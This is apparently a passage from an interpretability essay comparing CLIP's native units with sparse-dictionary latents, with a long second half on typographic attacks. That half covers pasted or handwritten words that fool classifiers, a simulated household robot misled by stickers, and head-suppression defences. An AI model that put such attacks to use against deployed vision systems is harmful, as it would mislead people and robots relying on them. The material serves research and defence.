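In every row, a threshold would perfectly separate the person from everything else. But the score is close to the minimum unless the other activations are almost exactly zero, so an excellent person unit could score 0.01 if it had a normal amount of background activity.

The dictionaries' scores also depend strongly on sparsity. For the last layer, the average latent scored 0.37 when only one latent could be active per image, 0.16 with 20, and 0.07 with 50. The dictionary with one active latent per image scored highest but reconstructed the activations worst, explaining only 31% of their variance, compared with 75% with 50 active latents.

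A fairer test would set each native unit to zero on all but the 2% of images that activate it most, since about 2% of the latents in a same-width dictionary are active for any one image. Pach and colleagues said they would release activations on 50,000 images for every unit in their user study, which would be enough to run this test. The native units might still do worse. The top images for one of them range from mobile phones to rulers, and zeroing its weaker activations would not change those images.

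The preprint's formula divides by the number of ordered image pairs, *N*(*N* − 1), while the later version's divides by the total weight. Under the preprint's formula, a latent active on 50 of 50,000 images could not score above about one in a million. Both versions report sparse latents with scores up to 1.00, so the published scores must come from the later formula.

### Which latents reach 1.00

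If a latent is active for only two images, its score is the similarity between them, so two nearly identical photographs give it a score of about 1.00. The widest dictionaries for the residual stream have 65,536 latents, of which roughly 22 are active per image. The average latent is therefore active for only about 17 of the 50,000 validation images, and some must be active for far fewer.

The lowest scores confirm this. The average similarity of *n* equally weighted images cannot be below −1/(*n* − 1), because *n* vectors cannot all point away from one another. The worst latents in these dictionaries score between −0.10 and −0.14, so each must depend almost entirely on at most about eight to eleven images. If some latents depend on a few images that don't look alike, others probably depend on a few that do. The scores of 1.00 may come from these latents, and a wider dictionary is also more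 likely to contain one.

This explanation is less convincing for the same-width dictionaries, where the average latent is active for about 1,000 images. Their best scores, between 0.57 and 0.86, are better evidence of selectivity than the scores of 1.00. Pach and colleagues also found that, in the last layer, widening the dictionary improved scores across the whole dictionary only up to four times the layer's width. At 64 times the width, scores were lower overall than in the same-width dictionary.

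Even a perfect version of the score would be a poor test for multimodal units, because DINOv2 measures how similar images look. For example, a unit might respond equally to photographs of a person, drawings of them and images of their written name. If images have a similarity of 0.6 within each format and 0.05 across formats, that unit scores about 0.23. A unit that responds only to the photographs gets a better score, 0.6, even though its response to the person is less general.

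### Where the native units come from

The native units in this comparison are coordinates of the residual stream and the final embedding, which lack the privileged basis of the channels where Goh and colleagues found person and region units. The finding that residual-stream coordinates are hard to interpret is therefore roughly what someone who accepts the Trump unit as a concept unit would expect. The comparison also leaves out the transformer's MLP units, whose second-order effects Gandelsman and colleagues traced.

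The class-token results suggest that some directions mixing many coordinates have top-activating images that are much more similar to one another than those of typical single coordinates. These results provide little evidence about the channels of RN50x4.

The average latent in the same-width dictionaries scored three to five times as high in layer 22 as in layer 11, so testing only layer 11 would have made the dictionaries look much less impressive.

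### Steering CLIP with units and latents

A selective latent may still have no effect on the output. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested this in ViT-B/32, with dictionaries of 49,152 latents for the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. They forced one latent at a time to a high value and measured how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. If *P*₍c₎ is the probability of word *c* before the change and *P̃*₍c₎ the probability after it, the *steerability* of the latent is essentially

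$$S = \text{average over images of }\sum_c(\tilde P_c-P_c)^2$$

If all the probability moves to one word that had almost none before, *S* is close to 1. If it spreads evenly over ten such words, *S* is about 0.1, which was the threshold for calling a latent steerable.

In layer 11, the last one, 1,322 of the 12,000 latents tested were steerable. About 100 of these moved nearly all the probability to one word, as a "dragon" latent did. A similar share of native units was steerable, and in the deeper layers both shares were typically 10% to 15%. The strongest native units also steered the output as well as latents did.

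The main advantage of the latents was their number. In a 25% sample of each, native units gave access to about 50 of the 5,000 words and latents to about 550. But the sample contained only 192 native units and more than 60 times as many latents, which reached only 11 times as many words. Native units therefore reached more words per component, although this is partly because thousands of latents will inevitably overlap in the words they reach. A dictionary with 768 latents, the same as the number of native units, would allow a fairer comparison.

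Another concern is that Joseph and colleagues increased the strength of the intervention until larger values made no further difference. At that point, the added vector presumably swamps the image's own activations. In the last layer, where little computation remains, the test then mostly measures whether the vector lies close to the embedding of one word. Random directions might pass it fairly often, so they would be a useful control. *S* also doesn't measure whether the words are related, and Joseph and colleagues point out that a latent could score well by promoting both "carrot" and "organization".

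Suppressing latents is a more natural test, because it removes something already there. CLIP can confuse blond hair with gender in photographs of celebrities, and its accuracy in the worst group was 77.8%. Joseph and colleagues selected latents that were more active for blond people and set them to zero. The best resulting accuracy for that group was 81.1%, compared with 78.9% when they did the same with native units. These percentages fit a group of 180 images, so the gain was six images with latents and two with native units. In a test with land birds and waterbirds on misleading backgrounds, suppressing latents raised the worst group's accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6%, and suppressing native units made no difference.

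The latents did better in both tests, but only slightly. Zero is the normal value for a latent when its concept is absent, but for a residual-stream coordinate it may be as unusual as any other value. Replacing each native unit's value with its average would therefore have been a fairer control than setting it to zero.

Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA, the model that describes images in words, by changing latents in its CLIP encoder. When they set a "pencil" latent to a high value, a love poem became a poem about pencils. Across 100 latents, LLaVA both mentioned the added concept and followed the original instruction in 42.4% of cases, compared with 35.8% for a rival method that uses the difference between average activations for two sets of inputs. For removing a concept without disturbing the description of unrelated images, the success rates were 52.5% with latents and 33.3% with the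 rival method.

Both methods use directions that mix many units, so this experiment doesn't compare latents with native units. It does show that some latents have specific effects on the output, but a latent for golden retrievers could trigger output about any kind of dog, and some latents had no clear effect.

### Does CLIP use the latents?

The dictionaries may succeed because CLIP represents its concepts along directions that mix units, and the dictionaries uncover those directions. Alternatively, training for sparsity may create tidy units that CLIP does not use.

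Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for the first interpretation in *From What to How*. They trained dictionaries of 30,000 latents on the class token after the last layer of several CLIP models. To estimate how much each latent contributes to the match between an image and a caption, they multiplied its activation by the rate at which the match changes with that activation. Deleting latents in order of estimated importance reduced the match much faster than deleting random ones. The important latents also tended to be easier to interpret.

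But this test has the same limitation as the bilinear formula for RN50x4. In any set of directions that adds up to the embedding, some will contribute more than others, and removing those will lower the match fastest. The link between importance and interpretability is more interesting, because there is no obvious reason why an arbitrary set of directions would show it.

If latents correspond to something real, separately trained networks should have matching ones. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested this in pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. They argue that two networks can share features but combine them differently in their units, so comparing units understates how much the networks share. For example, a unit that mixes three independent features equally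 has a correlation of only 0.58 (1/√3) with a unit that represents just one of them. If dictionaries separate the features, latents should match across networks better than units do.

In small artificial networks with 64 known features, dictionary latents matched better than native units when there were 16 or 32 units, but not when there were eight. In vision transformers trained on ImageNet, latents matched better in both layers tested. In ResNet-50, they matched better in a deep layer but worse in an intermediate one. Longon and colleagues suggest that features in the intermediate layer may already be fairly separate, so the dictionary's errors outweigh the benefit of separating them further. If so, whether units or latents look more fundamental depends on the layer, even within one network.

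The ResNet-50 result is more relevant to the person units, because the native values came just before a ReLU and so had a privileged basis. Even there, the latents agreed better than the native units in the deep layer. This weakens the idea that deep convolutional networks generally align their features with single units. A few units could still be well aligned, since the comparison averages over the whole layer. These networks also learned from fixed labels rather than captions.

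Longon and colleagues admit that the dictionaries may have constructed new representations instead of uncovering existing ones. This possibility is harder to dismiss because their linear regressions predicted one network's activations from the other's less accurately when latents replaced native units in both real networks. They attribute the drop to accumulated reconstruction errors, which is plausible because dictionaries lose a good deal of information. In CLIP ViT-L/14, Pach and colleagues' dictionaries left between 21% and 36% of the variance unexplained when about 20 latents were active.

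Latents also have some of the same faults as units. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared latents for CLIP and DINOv2 with attributes that people had labelled. They consistently got better matches when they let several latents represent one attribute. For instance, a bird's striped belly might involve one latent for stripes and another for the belly. This suggests that many concepts that people name are patterns over a few latents, just as boredom seemed to be a pattern over a few units in RN50x4.

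They then generated pairs of images that differed in a single attribute, such as a plain belly and a striped one, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off. Wider dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes, so the near-perfect latents of very wide dictionaries may be less meaningful than they look. Of the measures Klotz and colleagues evaluated, only their own reliably distinguished trained dictionaries from ones with random weights.

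Each interpretation may hold for only some latents. The dragon and pencil latents probably capture something that CLIP represents, while a latent that is active for eight unrelated photographs probably does not.

A direct test for the Trump unit would be to train a sparse dictionary on the last convolutional layer of RN50x4 and find the latent that responds most selectively to him. The latent's decoder direction has one weight for each of the layer's 2,560 channels. If nearly all the weight were on the Trump unit, the dictionary would have recovered the native unit even though it could combine channels. If the weight were spread over dozens of channels, and the latent identified new pictures of Trump much better than the unit did, the unit would be only the most noticeable part of a code distributed across channels. The training images would have to include many pictures of Trump, so ImageNet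 alone would not be enough.

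## Typographic attacks and what they show about units

A *typographic attack* adds written words to an object or image so that the model classifies it by the words. Goh and colleagues tried this because they had seen single units react strongly to the name of a thing as well as to the thing itself, which suggested that a handwritten label might be enough to fool the model. They put misleading labels on everyday objects, and the labels often changed the model's answer. In the best-known case, a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it made the model more likely to classify a real apple as an iPod.

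Goh and colleagues also wrote that such attacks only work on models with multimodal units. If so, every successful attack would be evidence that a model has them. But a written word can change a model's answer in several ways, and only some involve a single unit that represents a concept.

### Eight copies of a word

To measure how often the attacks succeed, Goh and colleagues pasted a word onto each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always in the same font and at the same eight places. Their linear classifier on RN50x4 got 74.2% of the images right before the attack. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier's top answer changed to the target class.

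| Target class | Pasted text | Pixels changed | Success | How they found the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | 7.59% | 95.4% | looking at units |
| Great white shark | "shark" | 8.33% | 62.2% | trying class names |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | 8.44% | 46.5% | looking at units |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% | looking at units |

The classifier was already wrong about 25.8% of the images before the attack. Even if "trash" worked on all of those, it must also have changed about 94% of the correct answers. The lower figures understate the disruption because they count only changes to the target class. If the dollar signs changed "sofa" to "cash machine", that counted as a failed attack.

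The last column matters for the dispute about units. One unit responds to piggy banks, the words "price" and "cheap", and the dollar sign. Another responds to waste containers, necklaces, and the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". The researchers used these responses to choose what to write, but they found "shark", "pizza", "rifle", "radio", "iPod" and "library" by searching the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked. That search requires no knowledge of units, so the success of "shark" is little evidence about them.

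"Meow" is more interesting, since it isn't in the name of the class. But a person could easily think of it without looking at any units, and Goh and colleagues don't report how many of the words they found using units failed. A fairer test would be to find the words that most activate the unit that contributes most to each class, then do the same for the best axis after a random rotation. If the units' words worked better as attacks, that would be evidence that units are special.

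### The Stroop comparison

Goh and colleagues compared the attacks to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and less accurate at naming the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour, such as "green" in red ink. The researchers used CLIP's zero-shot method to classify such images by ink colour. CLIP can't slow down for difficult images, and its error rate was very high.

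In both effects, a written word competes with something else in the picture. People can usually still name the ink because they understand that the word is irrelevant. CLIP's training did little to teach it this, since a caption that repeats the words in a picture is often the right one. Matching "green" to an image of the word "green" is therefore a mistake only by the rules of the test. CLIP may represent both the word and the colour well but give the word more weight, so the errors don't show that it confuses the two.

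### How vulnerable later models are

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on a much wider range of models. They took 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The photographs covered 660 objects and 206 words or phrases. Each model had to choose either the object or the word on the note as the label. For comparison, the researchers made a second set of images with the writing digitally covered and a third with the writing replaced by a printed font.

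Across 99 models that match images with text, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and the printed words by 36. The table gives accuracy for some of these models and for four that give written answers to questions about images.

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, RN50 | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 40.1% |
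| ViT-L/14 trained on CommonPool | 99.5% | 74.7% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's original models chose the word more often than the object. On average, its ResNets chose the object 35.8% of the time and its transformers 43.6%, while random guessing would give 50%. The best of the newest systems tested, from 2025, had largely overcome this simple form of the attack.

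Training data made a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten models with the same ViT-B/16 design, trained on different datasets, and their accuracy under attack ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. All ten have the same layers and nonlinear functions, and therefore the same kind of privileged basis, so the presence of such a basis can't explain why some are more vulnerable than others. The more robust models may be worse at reading. This would fit the results for one family of datasets, DataComp, where accuracy under attack was 80.1% for the large version and 68.4% for the extra-large one. But Westerhoff and colleagues didn't measure how well these models read, and they didn't look for multimodal units, so their results can't confirm that the attack only works on models with such units.

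Both LLaVA versions in the table use the same image encoder, OpenAI's high-resolution ViT-L/14, which scored only 33.9% on its own. With the larger language model, LLaVA identified the object 84.9% of the time. The object must therefore still be recoverable from the encoder's activations, even when the encoder's own answer would be the word. The comparison is imperfect because LLaVA reads the vectors for image patches, while CLIP computes its answer from the class token. Westerhoff and colleagues also replaced LLaVA's encoder with a more robust one and trained the system in the same way, but its robustness didn't clearly improve.

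These mistakes matter more when a machine acts on them. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, simulated a household robot that had to find an object and carry it somewhere else. They placed stickers naming the target object around the home. If a sticker appeared in the part of the image that showed a different object, CLIP could mislabel that object, and the robot stored the label in its map of the room. The label stayed there after the sticker was out of view, and in some runs the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object.

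Iranmanesh and Liu's attack succeeded in 67.8% of the 59 runs in which they could attribute a failure to the sticker. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 80%. They had also changed the robot's software to let CLIP overrule another system, DETIC, which they considered immune to the attack. The experiment shows how far an error by CLIP can spread through a robot's software, but it gives less evidence about how many existing robots would make that error.

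### Matching a meaning or matching a spelling

Suppose someone writes "pizza" on a picture of a dog and CLIP prefers the caption "pizza". The word may have activated the same features as a real pizza, as the multimodal account suggests, or CLIP may have matched the spelling in the picture to the spelling in the caption. Pictures on the internet often contain words that their captions repeat, so training rewards the model for matching written words with the same words in captions, whether or not it connects them with what the things they name look like.

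A typographic attack could succeed through spelling alone. Suppose the embedding space has one direction for the look of a pizza and another, at right angles to it, for the written word. The caption "pizza" has a component of 0.8 along the first and 0.6 along the second. The labelled picture of a dog has no component along the first and 0.5 along the second, so its score for "pizza" is 0.3. If its score for "dog" is only 0.25, the attack succeeds. In this example the image encoder represents the written word and a photograph of a pizza entirely separately, so the attack does not depend on a multimodal unit.

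Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, found evidence for both routes. They rendered random strings of letters as images and had CLIP find the matching string among 20,000. CLIP correctly matched 61.8% of the nonsense strings, compared with 76.4% of real words. A string such as "vfnpcd" has no meaning for a unit to respond to, so CLIP must be able to match spelling without relying on meaning.

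They also used the image encoder alone to match photographs with images of written class names. This matched 10.6% of ImageNet photographs with the right name, compared with 0.1% by chance, which shows that the encoder represents written words and photographs of what they name somewhat similarly. But the usual zero-shot method, which uses captions from the text encoder, got 56.7%, so images of written names work much less well than captions.

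The original attacks are better evidence of shared features than the zero-shot attacks in SCAM. Goh and colleagues used a classifier trained on photographs without captions, so the written word "trash" could change the label only by moving the activations in a direction the classifier had learned from pictures of waste containers. In a zero-shot attack, the word could instead succeed by matching the spelling of a caption. However, real bins often have words on them, so the classifier may have learned to use the writing as well as the bin.

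### Separating what CLIP sees from what it reads

If spelling and appearance lie along different directions, we should be able to remove one and keep the other. Materzyńska and colleagues did this with a learned projection of the final embedding. They pasted random words onto ImageNet photographs and trained a matrix *W* to move each altered photograph closer to the original photograph and its class, and away from the pasted word. A second version kept the written word and discarded the object. In both versions, a penalty kept the directions in *W* nearly perpendicular, so that the projection dropped some dimensions without distorting the rest.

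Reading worked best with 64 of the embedding's 512 dimensions, and the researchers used 256 for ignoring text. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, the projection that ignores text raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%, although its training had included only digitally pasted words. On ImageNet photographs with pasted words, accuracy rose less, from 33.0% to 40.6%. It fell from 56.7% to 50.4% on those without, so the projection also removed something useful for recognising objects.

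These results show that much of the written content is separable from the visual content in the embedding, but not how either is arranged in units. The embedding has no privileged basis, and each direction in *W* mixes all its coordinates. In RN50x4, a separable embedding could arise from a layer with some units for spelling and others for concepts, and Goh and colleagues found units of both kinds. It could equally arise from a layer in which every unit carried a little of each.

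### The attention heads that carry written words

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for where in CLIP written words begin to affect its answer. They studied transformer versions of CLIP in five sizes, using photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and pasting the name of a wrong class on each photograph. At every layer, they trained two linear classifiers on the class token, one to identify the object and the other to identify the word.

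Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for the word stayed low through the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half, and exceeded 99% by the last layer. Both usually rose after an attention layer and fell after an MLP block, so the researchers searched among the attention heads.

To find the heads that look at text, they pasted words near the bottom of 10,000 photographs. If *A*ₜ(*x*) is the attention that the class token pays to patch *t* of image *x* through a given head, the head's typographic attention score is

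$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)}$$

The fraction is how much of a head's attention to patches falls on the text. The text area covered the bottom two of 14 rows of patches, so a head that spread its attention evenly would get about 0.14 for each image. Most heads in the smallest model showed no preference for the text, but a few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average.

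The highest-scoring head in that model also attended more to patches when an image contained writing. It even responded to a group of supposedly plain photographs that turned out to contain watermarks and copyright notices. When an image has no writing, the class token mostly attends to itself through this head, so the head adds little from the patches.

The defence, also called Dyslexify, goes through the heads from the highest score to the lowest. It stops a head from writing to the class token if this improves accuracy on images with misleading words. The search ends when accuracy on plain images has dropped by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement. It never removed more than 10.1% of a model's heads.

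Hufe and colleagues then tested whether these heads cause the mistakes. They set the class token's attention to itself to a chosen value α and rescaled its attention to the patches to add up to 1 − α. For example, if a head gives 0.5 to the class token and 0.3 and 0.2 to two patches, setting α to 0.8 changes the patches' shares to 0.12 and 0.08. Raising α weakened the attack, and lowering it strengthened the attack. This is more convincing than switching the heads off, because the effect varies with α in both directions.

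Removing the heads raised accuracy on the images with pasted words by 16.7 to 22.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Part of that gain could be because the researchers chose the heads using images of the same kind, but accuracy also rose by 11.9 to 16.6 points on RTA-100, a separate collection of typographic attacks. On three ordinary datasets, accuracy mostly changed by no more than one point, and the largest loss was 1.7 points, on types of aircraft. In a medical model that classifies skin lesions, misleading words lowered accuracy by up to 22%, and removing the heads recovered up to 19.3%.

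This account is incomplete because the attention score shows where a head attends but not what it copies. A head could attend to a word and pass on only the fact that something is there.

### Finding the heads without labels

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to close this gap by examining what each head contributes. They trained sparse dictionaries on the attention heads in the last fifth of each model's layers, using a separate encoder for each head so that each latent belongs to one head. They then scored the latents in two ways.

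The *clarity score* is the average similarity in CLIP's embedding space between the images that activate a latent. A latent for Siamese cats scores high because the pictures look alike, while a latent for text scores low because a book cover, a watermark and a shampoo bottle have little in common apart from the writing. Calculating the score requires no labels or pasted words.

The other score measures how much a latent depends on the patches that contain text. Let *a*ⱼ be the head's attention to patch *j*, and let *g*ⱼ be how well what the head would copy from that patch matches the latent. The latent's total input from the head is *b* = Σ*a*ⱼ*g*ⱼ. If *s*ⱼ is the raw attention score, before the step that makes the weights add up to 1, then

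$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j}=a_j\,(g_j-b)$$

More attention to a patch therefore increases the latent's input only if that patch contributes more than the current average. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a patch with text, where *g* is 3, and one without, where *g* is 1. Then *b* is 2, and the derivative is +0.5 for the patch with text and −0.5 for the other. Liu and colleagues kept the positive values, averaged them separately over patches with and without text, and calculated the text's share of the total.

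For each method, they averaged the scores of each head's latents and selected the heads whose averages stood out from the rest of their layer. They then set α to 1, which stopped those heads from passing anything from image patches to the class token. The table gives accuracy averaged over five models. "Edited scenes" are ImageNet photographs to which an image generator added writing, such as neon signs and billboards. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that adds a learned token to each class name in the text encoder and leaves the image encoder unchanged.

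| Defence | Plain photographs | RTA-100 | Labelled objects from Materzyńska and colleagues | Edited scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 71.4% |
| Clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| Text's share | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 76.7% |

The largest gain in any single test was 46.9 percentage points, for ViT-H/14 on the labelled objects. The average drop on plain photographs was at most one point, but the largest model, ViT-bigG/14, dropped 3.3 points when heads were selected by clarity. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large reduced that drop to 0.4 points and kept most of the benefit.

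Liu and colleagues also suppressed random sets of heads from the same layers. Averaged over 20 draws per model, the change in accuracy on attacked images ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 points across models, and most models lost a lot of accuracy on plain photographs. Suppressing the heads chosen by clarity raised accuracy on attacked images by 12.8 to 23.3 points, more than the best random draw in every model, though in the largest model the best random draw came within 0.2 points. Suppressing the chosen heads therefore works better than suppressing a typical random set, but suppressing other heads can also help.

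The dictionaries may not have been essential. In both models tested, ranking heads by a similar gradient without any latents predicted the effect of suppressing each head slightly better than the text's share did. So the evidence that these heads matter doesn't depend on whether the latents correspond to anything CLIP uses.

Defense-Prefix supports the idea that captions match the spelling of words in the image. It does not change how any unit in the image encoder responds to the written word, yet it raised accuracy on the edited scenes by more than 12 points and barely lowered it on plain photographs. Much of the attack's damage must therefore depend on how strongly the captions weight directions that the model hardly needs for recognising objects.

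### From a changed answer to a unit

The argument from typographic attacks to units is roughly as follows. One unit responds to both waste containers and the word "trash", and the classifier uses its activation as evidence for a waste container. Writing "trash" on a picture of a dog activates the unit and changes the classifier's answer, so the unit must have caused the mistake.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the word changes many other activations at the same time. A distributed code predicts the same mistake as long as written words and pictures move the activations in a similar direction. Suppose the word shifts the activations by a total distance of 30, exactly along the direction that the classifier uses for waste containers. The shift could affect one unit or be spread equally over 100:

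| | One unit | 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Change in each unit | 30 | 3 |
| Classifier's weight on each unit | 1 | 0.1 |
| Change in the score | 30 | 30 |
| Change left after removing the effect on one unit | 0 | 29.7 |

The attack is equally successful in both columns, and only the last row distinguishes them. To fill in that row for a real model, researchers would have to intervene on the unit during an attack. Setting it to zero would be a crude way to do this, since the picture itself may also activate the unit. It would be better to give the unit the value it has for the same picture without the word. Let *S* be the score of the wrong label minus the score of the right one. The share of the attack that goes through the unit is then

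$$R=\frac{S_{\text{attacked}}-S_{\text{restored}}}{S_{\text{attacked}}-S_{\text{plain}}}$$

This share is more informative than whether the answer changes back. If "trash" beats "dog" only narrowly, restoring almost any unit that contributes to the attack, even one with a tiny share, could reverse the answer.

RN50x4 is a good model for this test because so little happens after its last convolutional layer that later steps can hardly compensate for changes to the units. If the classifier takes the units' activations directly as input, researchers can calculate each unit's share of the attack without intervening. That share is the unit's weight times its change in activation, divided by the sum of these products over all units. Researchers could rank the 2,560 units by share and count how many they need to account for, say, 90% of the attack, then repeat the count after random rotations of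 the activation space.

If one to five units were enough before the rotation and hundreds were necessary afterwards, the attacks would be strong evidence for single units. If the counts were similar, the attacks would give no reason to prefer units to other directions. An intermediate result, with perhaps 20 units, would suggest a code made of short sums, like those Goh and colleagues found for emotions. The result may also differ between words, since one unit responds to "trash" and many other words presumably have no such unit.

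There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. Goh and colleagues' check on the emotion units used a blank image, so it doesn't show that an attack depends on any unit. In work on defences against typographic attacks, Hufe and colleagues and Liu and colleagues suppressed attention heads, and Joseph and colleagues suppressed dictionary latents.

### Why a head is not a unit

Attention heads are too coarse a unit to test for a local code, even though only a tenth of them carry the written word. In ViT-B/16, each head passes on a vector of 64 numbers, and different words can correspond to different directions in that space. Removing a head blocks "trash", "pizza" and every other word that passes through it, so the experiment can't show whether any one of them has a unit of its own.

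The 64 numbers don't have a privileged basis either. A head multiplies its input by two matrices in turn, with no nonlinear function between them, so rotating its internal coordinates need not change its output. A "trash coordinate" inside a head would be as arbitrary as a coordinate of the final embedding.

The heads also seem to respond to writing in general. Liu and colleagues repeated their measurement of the text's share with scrambled letter shapes in place of words. The resulting ranking of heads had a correlation of 0.98 with the original in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14. A method that picks out nearly the same heads for meaningless marks can't be detecting a response to particular concepts. In ViT-B/16, plain borders also gave a useful ranking, so some of its "text" heads may just attend to whatever is at the edge of the image. (Liu and colleagues call some of their examples "neurons",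 but these are latents in the dictionaries, not CLIP's own units.)

The heads could still carry information from selective units. Hufe and colleagues found that MLP blocks tend to make words harder to read from the class token, but these blocks also process the image patches, where a unit might recognise a word before any head copies it. Gandelsman and colleagues measured this route with second-order effects. One could calculate those effects for the text heads alone during an attack and count how many MLP units account for most of the shift towards the wrong label. A handful of units for each word would support the case for single units in transformers, while hundreds of units, each contributing to many words, would support a distributed code.
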